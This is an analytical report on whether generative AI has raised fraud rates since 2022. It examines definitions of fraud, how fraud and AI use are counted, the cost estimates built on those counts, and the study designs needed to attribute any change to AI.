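# Has generative AI raised fraud rates? The evidence since 2022

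## What counts as fraud, and where generative AI could change it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. It came into wide public use in late 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Fraud is deception for gain, and generative AI can produce much of the material used to commit it, including letters, voices, photographs, identity documents, invoices and student essays. In *Transforming fraud detection with generative AI*, Federal Reserve Financial Services, which provides payment services to US banks, warns that fraud risks have grown in scale and sophistication as criminals gain access to the tools. Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026) express the same view in their title, *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*.

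Warnings like these tend to combine three separate claims: that criminals use AI, that fraud has risen, and that AI caused the rise. Each can be true without the next. A fraudster who has a chatbot write the emails he once wrote himself is using AI, but if he sends as many as before and fools as many people, fraud has not increased. Fraud can also rise for other reasons. Jagtiani and colleagues themselves mention faster payment systems, which leave banks and customers less time to check a request, alongside cheap deepfakes (synthetic or AI-altered audio, images or video that imitate a real person or event).

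### Deception for gain

English law defines fraud broadly. Under the *Fraud Act 2006*, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation with the intention of gaining something or causing someone a loss. The offence does not require anyone to believe the lie or lose anything by it, and it covers lies typed into an automated system as well as those told to a person.

Researchers who want to count victims need a narrower definition. In *Framework for a Taxonomy of Fraud*, Beals, DeLiema and Deevy (2015) classified fraud for use in US crime surveys. They define it as knowingly deceiving a victim about promised goods, services or other benefits for monetary gain, and they count a case only if the victim lost money. They exclude identity theft because someone whose card number a thief has copied never agreed to anything. They also admit that fraud can be hard to tell from ordinary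 bad business, since a seller who fails to ship an item may be dishonest or just disorganised. Their test is whether the seller deliberately drew the buyer into a deal that no reasonable person would have accepted knowing the truth.

The choice of definition affects whether AI appears to increase fraud. A phishing email imitates a trusted sender to get passwords or money. If every recipient deletes it, the sender has still committed fraud under English law, but Beals and colleagues would not count it. If AI mostly multiplies failed attempts, fraud would rise sharply under the English definition and stay flat under theirs.

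The broad sense is more useful for surveying what generative AI might affect, because many of the possible victims are organisations, such as an employer deceived by a fake applicant, an insurer by a doctored photograph, or a lender by a synthetic identity (an invented person assembled from real and false details). It also covers fake reviews, where the seller gains and many buyers each lose a little.

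Cheating at school or university is harder to classify as fraud. The European Network for Academic Integrity's glossary entry *Academic Fraud* (2022) covers acts that break academic rules and are meant to deceive for unfair advantage, and the Council of Europe's *Student perceptions and awareness of education fraud* has a similar definition. Neither requires money to change hands. The *Fraud Act 2006*, by contrast, limits "gain" and "loss" to money and other property, so a better grade usually falls outside it. Universities deal with cheating under their own rules. The University of Cambridge's *Definition of Academic Misconduct* covers any attempt to gain unfair academic advantage, including plagiarism and contract cheating, which means paying someone else to do the work.

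Where the criminal law applies, it is aimed at the seller. The *Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022* made it an offence in England to provide a commercial service that completes all or part of an assignment on a student's behalf. Australia, Ireland and New Zealand had already banned selling essays, according to a statement from the plagiarism-software company Turnitin in FE News' *Turnitin welcomes UK Government essay mill ban*.

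Cheating is still worth studying alongside fraud proper because both involve passing off something false as genuine and collecting a reward for it. Coursework also has very high exposure, meaning how much of the work in a type of fraud generative AI can do or make easier. A chatbot can write the whole essay, and the student doesn't then have to get a payment past a bank. If easily produced text increases deception anywhere, it ought to do so in coursework.

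### The tools and their dates

Generative AI did not arrive all at once, and different frauds depend on different parts of it.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, on the date given in LIMSWiki's *ChatGPT*. In its launch post OpenAI (2022) made the chatbot free to use during what it called a research preview.
- January 2023: the start-up ElevenLabs opened a test version of its voice-cloning service, which needed only a few minutes of sample audio. As Lajka (2023) reported in *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy*, users could at first clone voices free and anonymously. The company began asking for payment details after it saw misuse, but free open-source programs could do the same job.
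- 23 January 2025: OpenAI released an agent that operates its own web browser, clicking and typing to carry out tasks, as the company described in *Introducing Operator* (2025). Access cost $200 a month, noted Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, who compared it with a demonstration by the AI company Anthropic the previous October. In July 2025 OpenAI moved the agent into ChatGPT itself.
- 25 March 2025: ChatGPT gained an image generator that could render text accurately, which OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) offered to free users too. Legible text is what separates a picture of a receipt from a usable forgery.
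- 21 April 2026: a successor added dense text and greater realism. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) acknowledged that, without safeguards, this could allow more convincing deepfakes.

Some of these abilities existed earlier for people with money or skill. Jagtiani and colleagues recount a case from the United Arab Emirates, public by October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, in which fraudsters cloned an executive's voice and persuaded a bank manager to approve a transfer of $35 million. In 2023 the tools became cheaper and easier to use, and the barriers stayed low. Consumer Reports reviewed voice-cloning products from six companies in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* and judged that four took no basic steps to stop unauthorised cloning. Four of the services charged nothing for a custom clone, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning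 scams* (2025).

Generative AI can explain a rise in a type of fraud only if tools capable of helping with it were already available. A jump in forged receipts during 2023 would need some other cause, most likely ordinary editing software, because the popular image generators of that year were bad at lettering. Any effect may also lag a tool's release, since criminals need time to adopt it.

### Attempts, success and average loss

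The money lost to any type of fraud is the product of three numbers:

losses = attempts × success rate × average loss

This is true by definition, but it is useful because any direct effect of AI on losses has to come through at least one of the three. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same model for cyberattacks, but split attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year. They call AI's effect on the number of attacks "volume uplift", its effect on the chance of success "efficacy uplift", and its help in reaching richer and better-defended victims "target uplift".

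Generative AI makes scam messages easier to write, which should increase the number of fraud attempts. Federal Reserve Financial Services says that criminals can now produce these messages quickly in several languages, and that the technology lets in newcomers who previously lacked the skill or fluency. The effect may be smaller than this suggests, because writing the message already took almost no effort per victim. Someone who emails a million people only has to write the email once, and *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) notes that scammers can reuse a successful story across victims and regions with small changes.

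Conversation is different because each one takes up somebody's time. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a study of whether chatbots will run a delivery-fee scam on an online marketplace, cites an estimate by UN investigators that criminals have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked people to run online scams from compounds in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. Software might replace that labour, but AI companies charge by the token, a small chunk of text. An attempt is worth making only if the success rate times the average loss exceeds the cost of the attempt. Suppose one conversation in 200 ends with a victim paying £100. Each conversation then brings in 50p on average, so the scammer loses money if it costs £1 and profits if it costs 10p. At 10p, he can also afford to target less promising people, until only one in 1,000 pays. A fall in cost therefore tends to raise the number of attempts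 and lower the success rate, so a count of attempts will exaggerate the harm.

Better impersonation could raise the success rate. A cloned voice can pass for a relative in distress, and forged papers or a deepfake can get an applicant through an identity check. A convincing fake invoice helps with business email compromise, in which criminals use a hijacked or imitated business account to redirect a payment. The average loss could rise or fall. The $35 million transfer shows that imitating the right person can bring in a very large sum, but automation also makes small thefts worthwhile, and a large number of them would lower the average.

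AI may also help with only part of a fraud. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) uses posts on Dread, a dark-web forum, to divide fraud into six stages. Users discuss AI mostly for the preparatory stages and rarely for those in which fraudsters carry out the deception and extract the money. Forum posts are a loose guide to what people do, but the general point seems right. If the hard part is moving stolen money before a bank freezes it, more persuasive messages will add less to fraud than their quality suggests.

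Defenders also have AI, which mostly affects how often fraud attempts succeed. Jagtiani and colleagues describe a Mastercard system that scores payments before the money moves, so that the sending bank can pause or block a suspicious one. They think such systems help mainly by delaying payments, which gives a person time to check them. Generative AI can also interpret free text, audio and images, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services, and can suggest to an analyst why a payment looks odd.

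The difficult case is authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks the victim into making the bank transfer. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) explains that the usual warning signs are absent because the customer uses their own device and password. The paper proposes using AI agents to engage scammers in conversations where the fraud cannot succeed.

Much of this defence relies on older predictive software and would have improved even without chatbots. Losses can therefore fall even when generative AI makes them higher than they would otherwise be.

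### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They describe a country of one million adults in which attempts double while losses fall.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2 without generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Success rate | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.25% |
| Victims | 5,000 | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| Average loss | £1,000 | £1,100 | £1,000 |
| Total losses | £5.0 million | £4.4 million | £2.5 million |
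| All payments | £10 billion | £11 billion | £11 billion |
| Losses per £100 paid | 5p | 4p | 2.3p |

Between the two years, the banks improved their screening, which alone would have halved the success rate. Generative AI doubled the number of attempts, many of them aimed at people unlikely to fall for them, and slightly increased the average amount stolen in each successful one. Losses fell by 12 per cent, so a newspaper could fairly report that fraud was down.

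The last column shows the counterfactual, the amount of fraud there would have been without generative AI. Nobody can observe it, and estimating it takes careful research design. AI added 1,500 victims and £1.9 million of losses compared with the counterfactual, even though both totals fell that year.

Now suppose investigators establish that the fraudsters used AI on 3,000 of the 4,000 victims. At most half of those cases can explain the 1,500 extra victims, even though the headline "Three quarters of fraud now involves AI" would be accurate. The other 1,500 are cases of displacement, where AI replaced another method in a fraud that would have happened anyway. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of underground cybercrime communities, describes a similar pattern in early adoption, with AI automating chores in large, low-profit schemes that were already running.

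Real fraud trends can also look different depending on whether one counts cases or money lost. Jagtiani and colleagues report, using figures from the banking trade body UK Finance, that the number of APP fraud cases in the United Kingdom fell by 20 per cent in 2024, while the money lost fell by only 2 per cent. The average loss per case therefore rose by more than a fifth.

### Rates, totals and the question itself

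A fraud rate divides fraud by the activity in which it could occur, giving figures such as incidents per person or losses per pound spent. A country that makes more payments each year can therefore lose more money to fraud even as each payment becomes safer. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, make a related criticism of counts of AI incidents, which don't separate how readily people report harm, how much they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use does harm. They propose putting every question in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subjects at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the harmful event and T the period of time.

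For fraud, the blanks can be filled in to ask quite different questions. Among adults with a bank account, how many receive a scam message in a year? Among those who receive one, how many lose money? Among insurance claims with a photograph attached, how many rest on a forged one? In the invented country, attempts per adult doubled, the share of attempts that succeeded fell by 60 per cent, and losses per £100 paid fell by a fifth. Mengesha and colleagues would class a pattern like this, with more opportunity for harm but less harm each time, as "mitigating", which suggests that safeguards are working. The safeguards in the invented country were working, but AI still cost the country £1.9 million.

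Whether generative AI has raised fraud rates therefore depends on which rate is measured and what it is compared with. Showing that AI raised a rate requires comparing it with what the rate would have been without AI, whereas annual statistics compare one year with another. Cheating and fake reviews often involve no sum of money to enter as the last factor of the formula, so the relevant rate is the share of essays or reviews that are false. A large rise in that share would be weak evidence of whether more people are losing their savings to scams.

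## How fraud and AI use are counted

A fraud enters the statistics only after someone notices it and tells an organisation that keeps a count. Many never get that far. A victim may mistake a fake investment for a bad one, or feel too embarrassed to tell anybody, and an insurer that has paid a forged claim has no reason to look at it again. The recorded total is therefore the product of three numbers:

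recorded cases = true cases × chance of being noticed × chance of being reported

The last term applies only to frauds that someone has noticed. It also has to account for whether the organisation counts the report, since some agencies leave certain kinds out of their totals.

Recorded fraud can rise while actual fraud stays the same. Suppose a country has 200,000 frauds every year. In the first year, victims notice 70 per cent of them and report 14 per cent of those, so the police record 19,600 cases. Then banks start sending alerts about odd payments, and the police replace a clumsy telephone line with a website. Victims now notice 75 per cent and report 18 per cent of those, so the police record 27,000 cases, 38 per cent more than in the first year.

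Recorded and actual fraud can also move in opposite directions. A large household survey in England and Wales found 31 per cent more fraud in the year to March 2025 than in the year before, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS) report *Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales* (2026). Over the same year, offences recorded by Action Fraud, then the public reporting service, fell by 4 per cent. Action Fraud recorded about seven offences for every 100 incidents in the survey estimate, down from about ten the year before. The comparison is rough because businesses also report to Action Fraud and the two series cover slightly different months.

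In December 2025 the City of London Police replaced Action Fraud with a new system, Report Fraud. In the year to June 2026 the survey estimate of fraud rose by 11 per cent and direct public reports rose by 15 per cent. The ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) attributes part of the rise in reports to the better system. Reports passed on by UK Finance rose by 79 per cent to about a million, mainly because it had involved its members more. Combined reports from the public, UK Finance and Cifas, a fraud-prevention body for businesses, rose by roughly 42 per cent, nearly four times the rise in the survey estimate.

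### What each source counts

The main sources on fraud differ in which of the three terms they depend on.

| Source | What it counts | What it misses | What can move it when fraud is flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to authorities | Incidents and losses that victims choose to report | Most fraud | Easier reporting, publicity, duplicates |
| Victim surveys | Incidents that people recall when an interviewer asks | Fraud the victim never noticed; usually businesses | Sampling error, new questions |
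| Bank-confirmed losses | Payments that a bank accepts were fraudulent | Cash, rejected claims, payments nobody queries | Refund rules, more banks supplying data |
| Detected fraud | Cases that an insurer, university or agency finds | Every deception that works | More checking, better tools |
| Vendor telemetry | Attempts that a security company's products log automatically | Everyone who is not a customer; usually whether anyone lost money | New customers, new detection rules |
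| Self-reported behaviour | People who admit to cheating or making false claims | People who lie about it or decline to answer | Wording, changing stigma |

Surveys can count fraud that victims didn't report, but not fraud they didn't notice. The ONS interviews people aged 16 and over in private households about the previous 12 months. It regards the results as a better guide to trends than recorded crime because changes in police practice don't affect them. The survey leaves out businesses and people living in care homes or student halls.

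The fraud total also depends on what counts as an incident. Of the 4.2 million frauds in the survey for the year to March 2025, about 3 million involved a loss, and the victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of those. In 79 per cent of incidents, the victim had no contact with the offender. Many of these were misuse of a card or bank account, where no chatbot or cloned voice persuaded the victim to do anything, although a phishing email may have captured the details earlier. A rise in the total can therefore come largely from frauds that involved little persuasion.

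The amount of fraud detected depends most heavily on detection effort. If an insurer receives 1,000 forged photographs every year and its new software catches 30 per cent of them instead of 20 per cent, detected forgeries rise by half. This is especially a problem for studying AI's effect on fraud, because worry about AI forgeries is a common reason for buying the software. Vendor telemetry has a similar weakness, and the companies that publish it usually sell protection against what they count. It can still give early notice of a new technique.

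Self-reports are sometimes the only way to learn about deception that nobody catches, so they are important for studying student cheating. But they depend on how willing students are to admit what they did, and that can change. If chatbots make a certain kind of help seem normal, more students may admit to it even if no more of them are doing it.

### Recognising AI in a single case

To count frauds that involve AI, someone must also recognise the AI, so the probability of recognition adds a fourth term to the identity. Often the only witness is the victim, who may be mistaken. Someone who sent money to a cloned voice may still believe it was a relative, while someone fooled by a good human mimic may have read about voice cloning and assume the voice was cloned. Victims of a well-written email have almost no way to tell whether AI wrote it.

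Investigators can identify AI use more reliably when they seize a computer or obtain chat logs, but most cases don't get that much attention. They can also tag a case as involving AI only if the form has a place to record it. The FBI's complaint centre began tracking AI-enabled crime only in 2025, so there are no earlier figures to compare with its first. It is also hard to tell from a tag how much the AI mattered, since the same tag could cover a deepfake that persuaded the victim or a chatbot that corrected the spelling.

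Detectors, which are programs that judge whether a text or image came from AI, at least make errors that researchers can measure. Sensitivity is the share of AI material that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of human material that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged share contains both successes and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

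Rearranging gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If AI wrote 100 of 10,000 scam emails, a detector with 80 per cent sensitivity would catch 80 of them. With 98 per cent specificity, it would also wrongly flag 2 per cent of the 9,900 human-written emails, or 198. People would therefore have written 71 per cent of the 278 flagged emails. Counting every flagged email as AI-written would put AI use at 2.8 per cent, when the true rate is 1 per cent. Correcting for the detector's sensitivity and specificity recovers the true rate: (0.0278 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01.

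The formula gives the true share only if the error rates are right. If the analyst assumes a specificity of 99 per cent, the same 278 flags imply a true share of 2.3 per cent. At 97 per cent the formula gives a negative number, meaning that false alarms alone should have produced more flags than the detector raised. When AI use is rare, an error of one percentage point in the specificity can overwhelm the estimate, and a vendor's tests on tidy essays may not show how well the detector works on hurried emails. Running the detector on text from before ChatGPT is a useful check, because nearly everything it flags there is a false alarm.

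Trends are more reliable than levels as long as the detector's error rates stay constant. But new models write differently, and a detector trained on old ones may miss more of their output. Suppose the share of emails written by AI rises from 10 to 16 per cent, while the share of those emails that the detector catches falls from 80 to 50 per cent. The flagged share of all emails then stays at just under 10 per cent, so AI use appears to have levelled off.

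### Estimating the AI share of a whole body of text

Another approach estimates the share of AI text across a set of documents rather than judging each one. Liang and colleagues (2024) used it in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* to study peer reviews at AI conferences because they found detectors unstable. They had a language model write a matching set of reviews from the instructions given to human reviewers, then measured how often each word occurred in the human and AI sets. After testing the method on mixtures with known AI shares, they estimated the share that best explained the words in the reviews under study.

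A single word can illustrate the principle. Suppose "underscore" appears in 1 per cent of human sentences and 5 per cent of AI sentences, and a new collection has it in 1.6 per cent. The AI share is then (1.6 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 15 per cent. This is the detector correction again, treating the word as a detector with a sensitivity of 5 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. The method can give a usable average across a million sentences, but it is too weak to justify accusing an individual writer.

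The full method combines many words. For each sentence, the researcher multiplies together the probabilities that a human would use each listed word that appears and omit each one that doesn't. Call the result P, and call the same product calculated from AI writing Q. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025), which applies the method to biomedical papers, gives the likelihood of a sentence as

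L(α) = (1 − α)P + αQ

where α is the AI share. The estimate is the value of α that makes all the sentences together most likely.

P has to come from writers like those under study. If one group already favoured the words that chatbots favour, the method will count its ordinary style as AI use. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) tests this by estimating AI use in scientific papers twice for each combination of country and field, once against a pooled benchmark and once against the group's own. It also runs both versions on papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when the correct estimate should be close to zero.

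A simpler variant needs no AI-written sample. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) extends the word frequencies of 2021 and 2022 in a straight line and treats any excess in later years as a minimum estimate of AI use. That works if nothing else changed the vocabulary. A new topic or fashion would also create an excess, as would people adopting chatbot phrases in their own writing.

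*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the mixture method outside science, to 687,241 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, and to corporate press releases, job advertisements and United Nations press releases. In the complaints, the estimated AI share rose from a false-positive level of 1.5 per cent before ChatGPT to 15.3 per cent in August 2023, then more slowly to 17.7 per cent in August 2024. On Newswire, a press-release service, it reached 24.3 per cent in December 2023 and stayed near that level. In the UN's releases it reached 13.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2024. Across all LinkedIn job advertisements the share was 3 to 4 per cent, though small firms used AI more.

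The method slightly overestimated AI use in the researchers' own tests. It estimated 1.8 per cent for complaints with no AI text, and 17.1 per cent when the true share was 15 per cent. Adjusted for this, the 17.7 per cent estimate for August 2024 corresponds to a little under 16 per cent. Liang and colleagues still describe their results as a lower bound, because the method misses AI text that people have edited heavily and text from models that imitate human writing well. They also can't tell whether the slowdown after 2023 means that adoption had levelled off or that newer models had become harder to detect.

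The jump in 2023 is far too large for false positives to explain, and it shows that ordinary people quickly began using AI to write formal letters. That isn't evidence that any of the letters were dishonest. The method estimates only the share of AI-written complaints in the whole collection, so nobody can use it to pick out those complaints and check whether they are honest.

### Whether AI also makes complaining easier

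Complaints are a main source of fraud statistics, so AI could raise recorded fraud by helping victims report it as well as by helping criminals commit it. A chatbot can help a victim find the right office, write to the authorities and fill in the form. If this raised the share of victims who report from 14 to 16 per cent, recorded fraud would rise by a seventh even if the actual amount of fraud stayed the same.

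There is good evidence that AI makes complaints more likely to succeed. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analysed 1,134,512 complaints to the CFPB from 2015 to 2024. It estimates that using AI raised the chance of getting relief from the company by 6.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). People who were otherwise likely to fare badly were more inclined to use AI, so simply comparing users with non-users would have understated the benefit. In three experiments with 1,010 participants, AI improved complaints by presenting them better, without changing the facts. The paper's 2023 preprint identified AI users with an AI detector, while Liang and colleagues used word frequencies. Both found a sharp rise in AI use after ChatGPT's release.

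AI may also increase the number of complaints, but this is less certain. The CFPB received 352,400 complaints in 2019, 994,000 in 2021, 1,657,600 in 2023, 3,187,900 in 2024 and 6,635,400 in 2025 (*Consumer Response Annual Report*, 2026). The total nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Credit reports were the subject of 88 per cent of the complaints in 2025. In *The CFPB is Correcting Flaws*, the CFPB blames several overlapping causes: credit-repair firms that use the complaint system as a business tool, social media influencers who urge their followers to complain, companies that dispute accurate information to raise credit scores, and AI tools that act for individuals. According to the law firm Orrick's summary of the annual report (2026), the CFPB also pointed to AI agents that let bad actors flood the system with "duplicative and spurious" submissions.

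A rough calculation suggests that AI was not the main cause of the rise in complaints at first. If the 17.7 per cent share applied to every complaint in 2024, AI would have helped with about 560,000. Complaints rose by 1.5 million that year, so even if nobody would have sent those 560,000 without AI, they would account for less than half of the increase. The calculation is shaky, since Liang and colleagues studied only some of the complaints and may have missed a lot of AI text. It also leaves out 2025, when complaints doubled again and agents that could fill in web forms went on sale.

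Other complaint offices describe something similar. Complaints to the European Ombudsman (2026), which handles grievances about EU institutions, rose by 54 per cent in 2025, from 2,264 to 3,490. It believes this is partly because AI tools suggest the office to people who ask for help. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23 per cent on a year earlier. It told Capital Brief (*AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*) that consumers were increasingly using AI to lodge them.

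These offices mostly deal with disputes against companies and public bodies, and none of the evidence measures how AI affects victims' reports of fraud to the police. Reports to Action Fraud fell in the year to March 2025, when chatbots were already widespread, so the effect may not be large everywhere. But the CFPB now says it cannot rely on its complaint data to reflect market conditions until it fixes the problems. Anyone using complaints to measure the trend in fraud after 2022 needs evidence that victims are as willing to report fraud as they were before.

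### Scaling up: the $148 billion estimate

Because most victims don't report fraud, campaigners and officials often estimate its full cost by multiplying the reported losses. The July 2026 update of the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) puts the cost of online scams and crimes to Americans at $148.2 billion in 2025. The federation, a consumer advocacy group, multiplied the $20.877 billion in losses reported to the FBI by 7.1.

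The multiplier comes from a 2017 US government survey in which 14 per cent of fraud victims said they had reported the crime to the authorities. Dividing one by 0.14 gives about 7.1. Consumer Federation of America acknowledged in the original March edition that this was a rate for incidents, and that applying it to dollars assumes people who lose large sums are no more likely to report than people who lose $50. If they are more likely, the estimate is too high. For example, if the victims who report account for 40 per cent of the money lost, the right multiplier would be 2.5 and the total for 2025 would be about $52 billion.

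The federation calls its estimate of $119 billion for 2024 a floor, which is hard to accept given the other surveys it cites. Reporting rates in those surveys range from 2.6 to 43 per cent, partly because they cover reports to different authorities. Applied to the $16.6 billion reported for 2024, those rates would give totals from about $39 billion to $640 billion. Even for contact with law enforcement specifically, a Pew Research Center survey in April 2025 found a rate of 26 per cent among people who had lost money online, which would give a 2024 total of $64 billion. Survey rates can also make the total too low, because a victim who tells the local police has reported the crime, but the FBI's complaint centre may never hear of it. The centre's head estimated in 2018 that it heard from only 10 to 12 per cent of victims.

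The federation's estimate of "true" losses adds no evidence that losses grew. The federation multiplied reported losses for 2024 and 2025 by the same number, so reported and estimated losses both rose by 25.8 per cent. If the reporting rate rose from 14 to 17.6 per cent between those years, true losses did not rise. A survey from 2017 can't show whether that happened.

The federation calculated its AI figure the same way, multiplying $893 million of AI-tagged losses by 7.1 to get $6.3 billion. This assumes that victims report AI fraud as readily as any other kind and that the tags are correct. The multiplier adjusts for unreported fraud, but not for complaints in which victims didn't realise AI was involved or wrongly blamed it. The $6.3 billion is part of the $148 billion total, although the federation's press release said that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion" (Consumer Federation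 of America, 2026). The 22,364 AI-tagged complaints are among the million or so that the FBI received that year, and they account for about 4 per cent of the losses both before and after the multiplication.

Britain's Home Office estimates losses from the household survey rather than from complaints, so a greater willingness to complain would not raise its estimate. In *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024*, Cornwell and Watkins (2026) took from the survey the number of frauds and the share of victims in each band of losses, such as £50 to £99. They assigned each incident the midpoint of its band and added up the results, arriving at £3.2 billion for individuals in England and Wales. The estimate is weakest for the largest losses, because a few interviewees account for a great deal of the money and the researchers had to assume £60,000 for every loss above £40,000. They think the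 total is probably too low.

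## What would show that AI caused a change

Even a perfect count of fraud would not show what caused it. Japan's Council of Anti-Phishing received 968,832 reports of phishing in 2022 and 2,454,297 in 2025, according to *フィッシング詐欺の現状と対策* ("Phishing fraud: the current situation and countermeasures"), a presentation by the chair of its steering committee (Katō [加藤], 2026). The increase can't be attributed to ChatGPT from those two figures alone, because reports had already risen seventeenfold between 2019 and 2022. In 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, they grew by 23 per cent, the slowest growth of any year since 2019.

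AI's effect on fraud is the difference between the fraud that happened and the fraud that would have happened without AI. A before-and-after comparison assumes that fraud would otherwise have stayed at its earlier level. For example, *Send to which account?* (2025), a paper on wasting scammers' time with chatbots, cites an October 2023 news report that linked ChatGPT to a 1,265 per cent rise in phishing emails. The figure came from the security company SlashNext. A rise over a period, however large, does not show how much of it ChatGPT caused, because other things changed in the same months.

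*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), which studied scam text messages posted on Reddit, found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that try to get the target to reply. ChatGPT and more phishing kits (cheap packages for setting up fake sites and messages) both became available in that period, so the timing alone doesn't show that AI caused the rise.

### What else changed

The end of the pandemic pushed different frauds in opposite directions. In the United States, identity theft complaints spiked while criminals were using stolen identities to claim relief payments. Raval and Rosenbaum's *The Cyclicality of Fraud*, which compares complaints with local employment, estimates that when employment rises by 1 per cent, identity theft complaints fall by 1.84 per cent and investment complaints rise by 2.76 per cent. A comparison that starts in 2020 or 2021 is therefore likely to hide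 any AI effect on identity theft and exaggerate the effect on investment scams.

Changes in cryptocurrency prices mostly make AI's effect on fraud look larger than it is. Bitcoin fell from about $69,000 in November 2021 to under $16,000 a year later, days before ChatGPT's release, and passed $100,000 in December 2024. Rising prices attract investors and increase the dollar value of the same number of stolen coins. Crypto crime can also grow quickly without chatbots. In 2021, criminals took a record $14 billion, 79 per cent more than the year before, according to figures from the tracing firm Chainalysis that Vanian (2022) reported in *Crypto crime just hit an all-time high of $14 billion*. Crime's share of crypto transactions fell that year from 0.62 to 0.15 per cent because legitimate use grew even faster.

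Scam compounds in Southeast Asia also push up fraud figures such as reported US losses, which more than doubled between 2021 and 2024. The compounds' effect is harder to separate from AI's. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, says the compounds are rapidly adopting AI tools. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes banning networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for tasks such as scripts and translation. If AI helped the compounds grow, a researcher who adjusts for their growth will remove part of AI's effect.

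Instant payments leave less time to stop a fraudulent transfer, so their spread would make AI's effect on fraud look larger than it is. They also arrived at different times in different countries, with Brazil launching Pix in November 2020 and the United States launching FedNow in July 2023. The European Banking Authority judged in 2022 that fraud risk was up to ten times higher for instant transfers than for ordinary ones, according to CMSPI's *State of the Industry Report* (2025). The same report gives a fraud rate for Pix of 0.007 per cent of transactions. That low rate doesn't rule out an effect from instant payments, because the same transactions might have had an even lower rate on a slower system.

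Data breaches can cause sudden bursts of phishing. emailexpert's *Mailbox Providers* describes one in Japan that began about 10 June 2026, when criminals sent phishing emails through hijacked accounts at domestic internet providers. If a breach happened soon after the release of an AI model, the resulting burst could easily be mistaken for an effect of the model.

Better bank controls reduce fraud losses, which hides any increase caused by AI. Finns lost €62.9 million to scams in 2024, while banks blocked another €44.3 million, according to industry figures cited by the Finnish communications agency Traficom. Without those blocks, losses could have been up to 70 per cent higher.

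Reimbursement rules can lower actual fraud while raising reported fraud, because they give banks a reason to block payments and victims a reason to come forward. In October 2024 the UK made banks refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the payments regulator, found that the value of these scams over Faster Payments, the UK's instant payment system, was about 21 per cent (£73 million) lower in the rule's first year than in 2023.

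The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no unaffected firms for comparison. It relied partly on the fact that fraud fell most at the firms with the highest rates beforehand, but firms often improve after an unusually bad year anyway. Frontier also argues that the rule may have prevented more than £73 million of fraud, because AI and the growth of online payments would probably have increased fraud without it. Measuring the rule's full effect therefore requires knowing AI's effect on fraud in Britain, and vice versa.

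### A break in a long trend

A better design uses many observations from before ChatGPT to estimate where fraud was heading, then looks for a jump or a bend. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, used this method, called interrupted time series analysis. They believe theirs is the first study to test warnings about AI and cybercrime statistically. Their model is

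Y = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × time since release + error

where Y is the number of reports in a week and "after" is 0 before 30 November 2022 and 1 from then on. β₂ measures a sudden jump and β₃ a change in the slope. The counterfactual is the earlier trend line, extended past the release.

They applied it to two databases. AbuseIPDB collects reports of internet addresses involved in hacking, spam and other abuse. From January 2022 to October 2023, the model found a jump of 1.12 million reported addresses a week (95 per cent confidence interval 0.63 to 1.61 million), about 24 per cent above the earlier trend. Chainabuse collects reports of cryptocurrency scams. The jump there was 722 reports a week (416 to 1,028), about 76 per cent, and the weekly count then grew faster than before. The Chainabuse result remained statistically significant after adjusting for the price of Bitcoin.

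The case for blaming ChatGPT for these big jumps is weak. AbuseIPDB covers many kinds of abuse besides fraud. The jump in addresses also came immediately, when criminals had barely had time to try the new tool, and then faded. By the model's estimates, the excess over the earlier trend shrank by 16,670 addresses a week, from 1.12 million to about 330,000 after eleven months. Luu and Samuel call this weekly decline trivial, and suggest that people became more aware of AI scams and that defences improved. The decline is not statistically significant, but it would be an odd effect of a technology that was spreading and improving all year.

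The crypto jump could also be due to the collapse of FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, which went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release. If the collapse led to more scams or more complaints, the increase would appear in this model as an effect of AI, and adjusting for the price of Bitcoin might not correct for this. Luu and Samuel point out that a control series (a similar count that AI should not affect) can help rule out other explanations, but their results do not include one.

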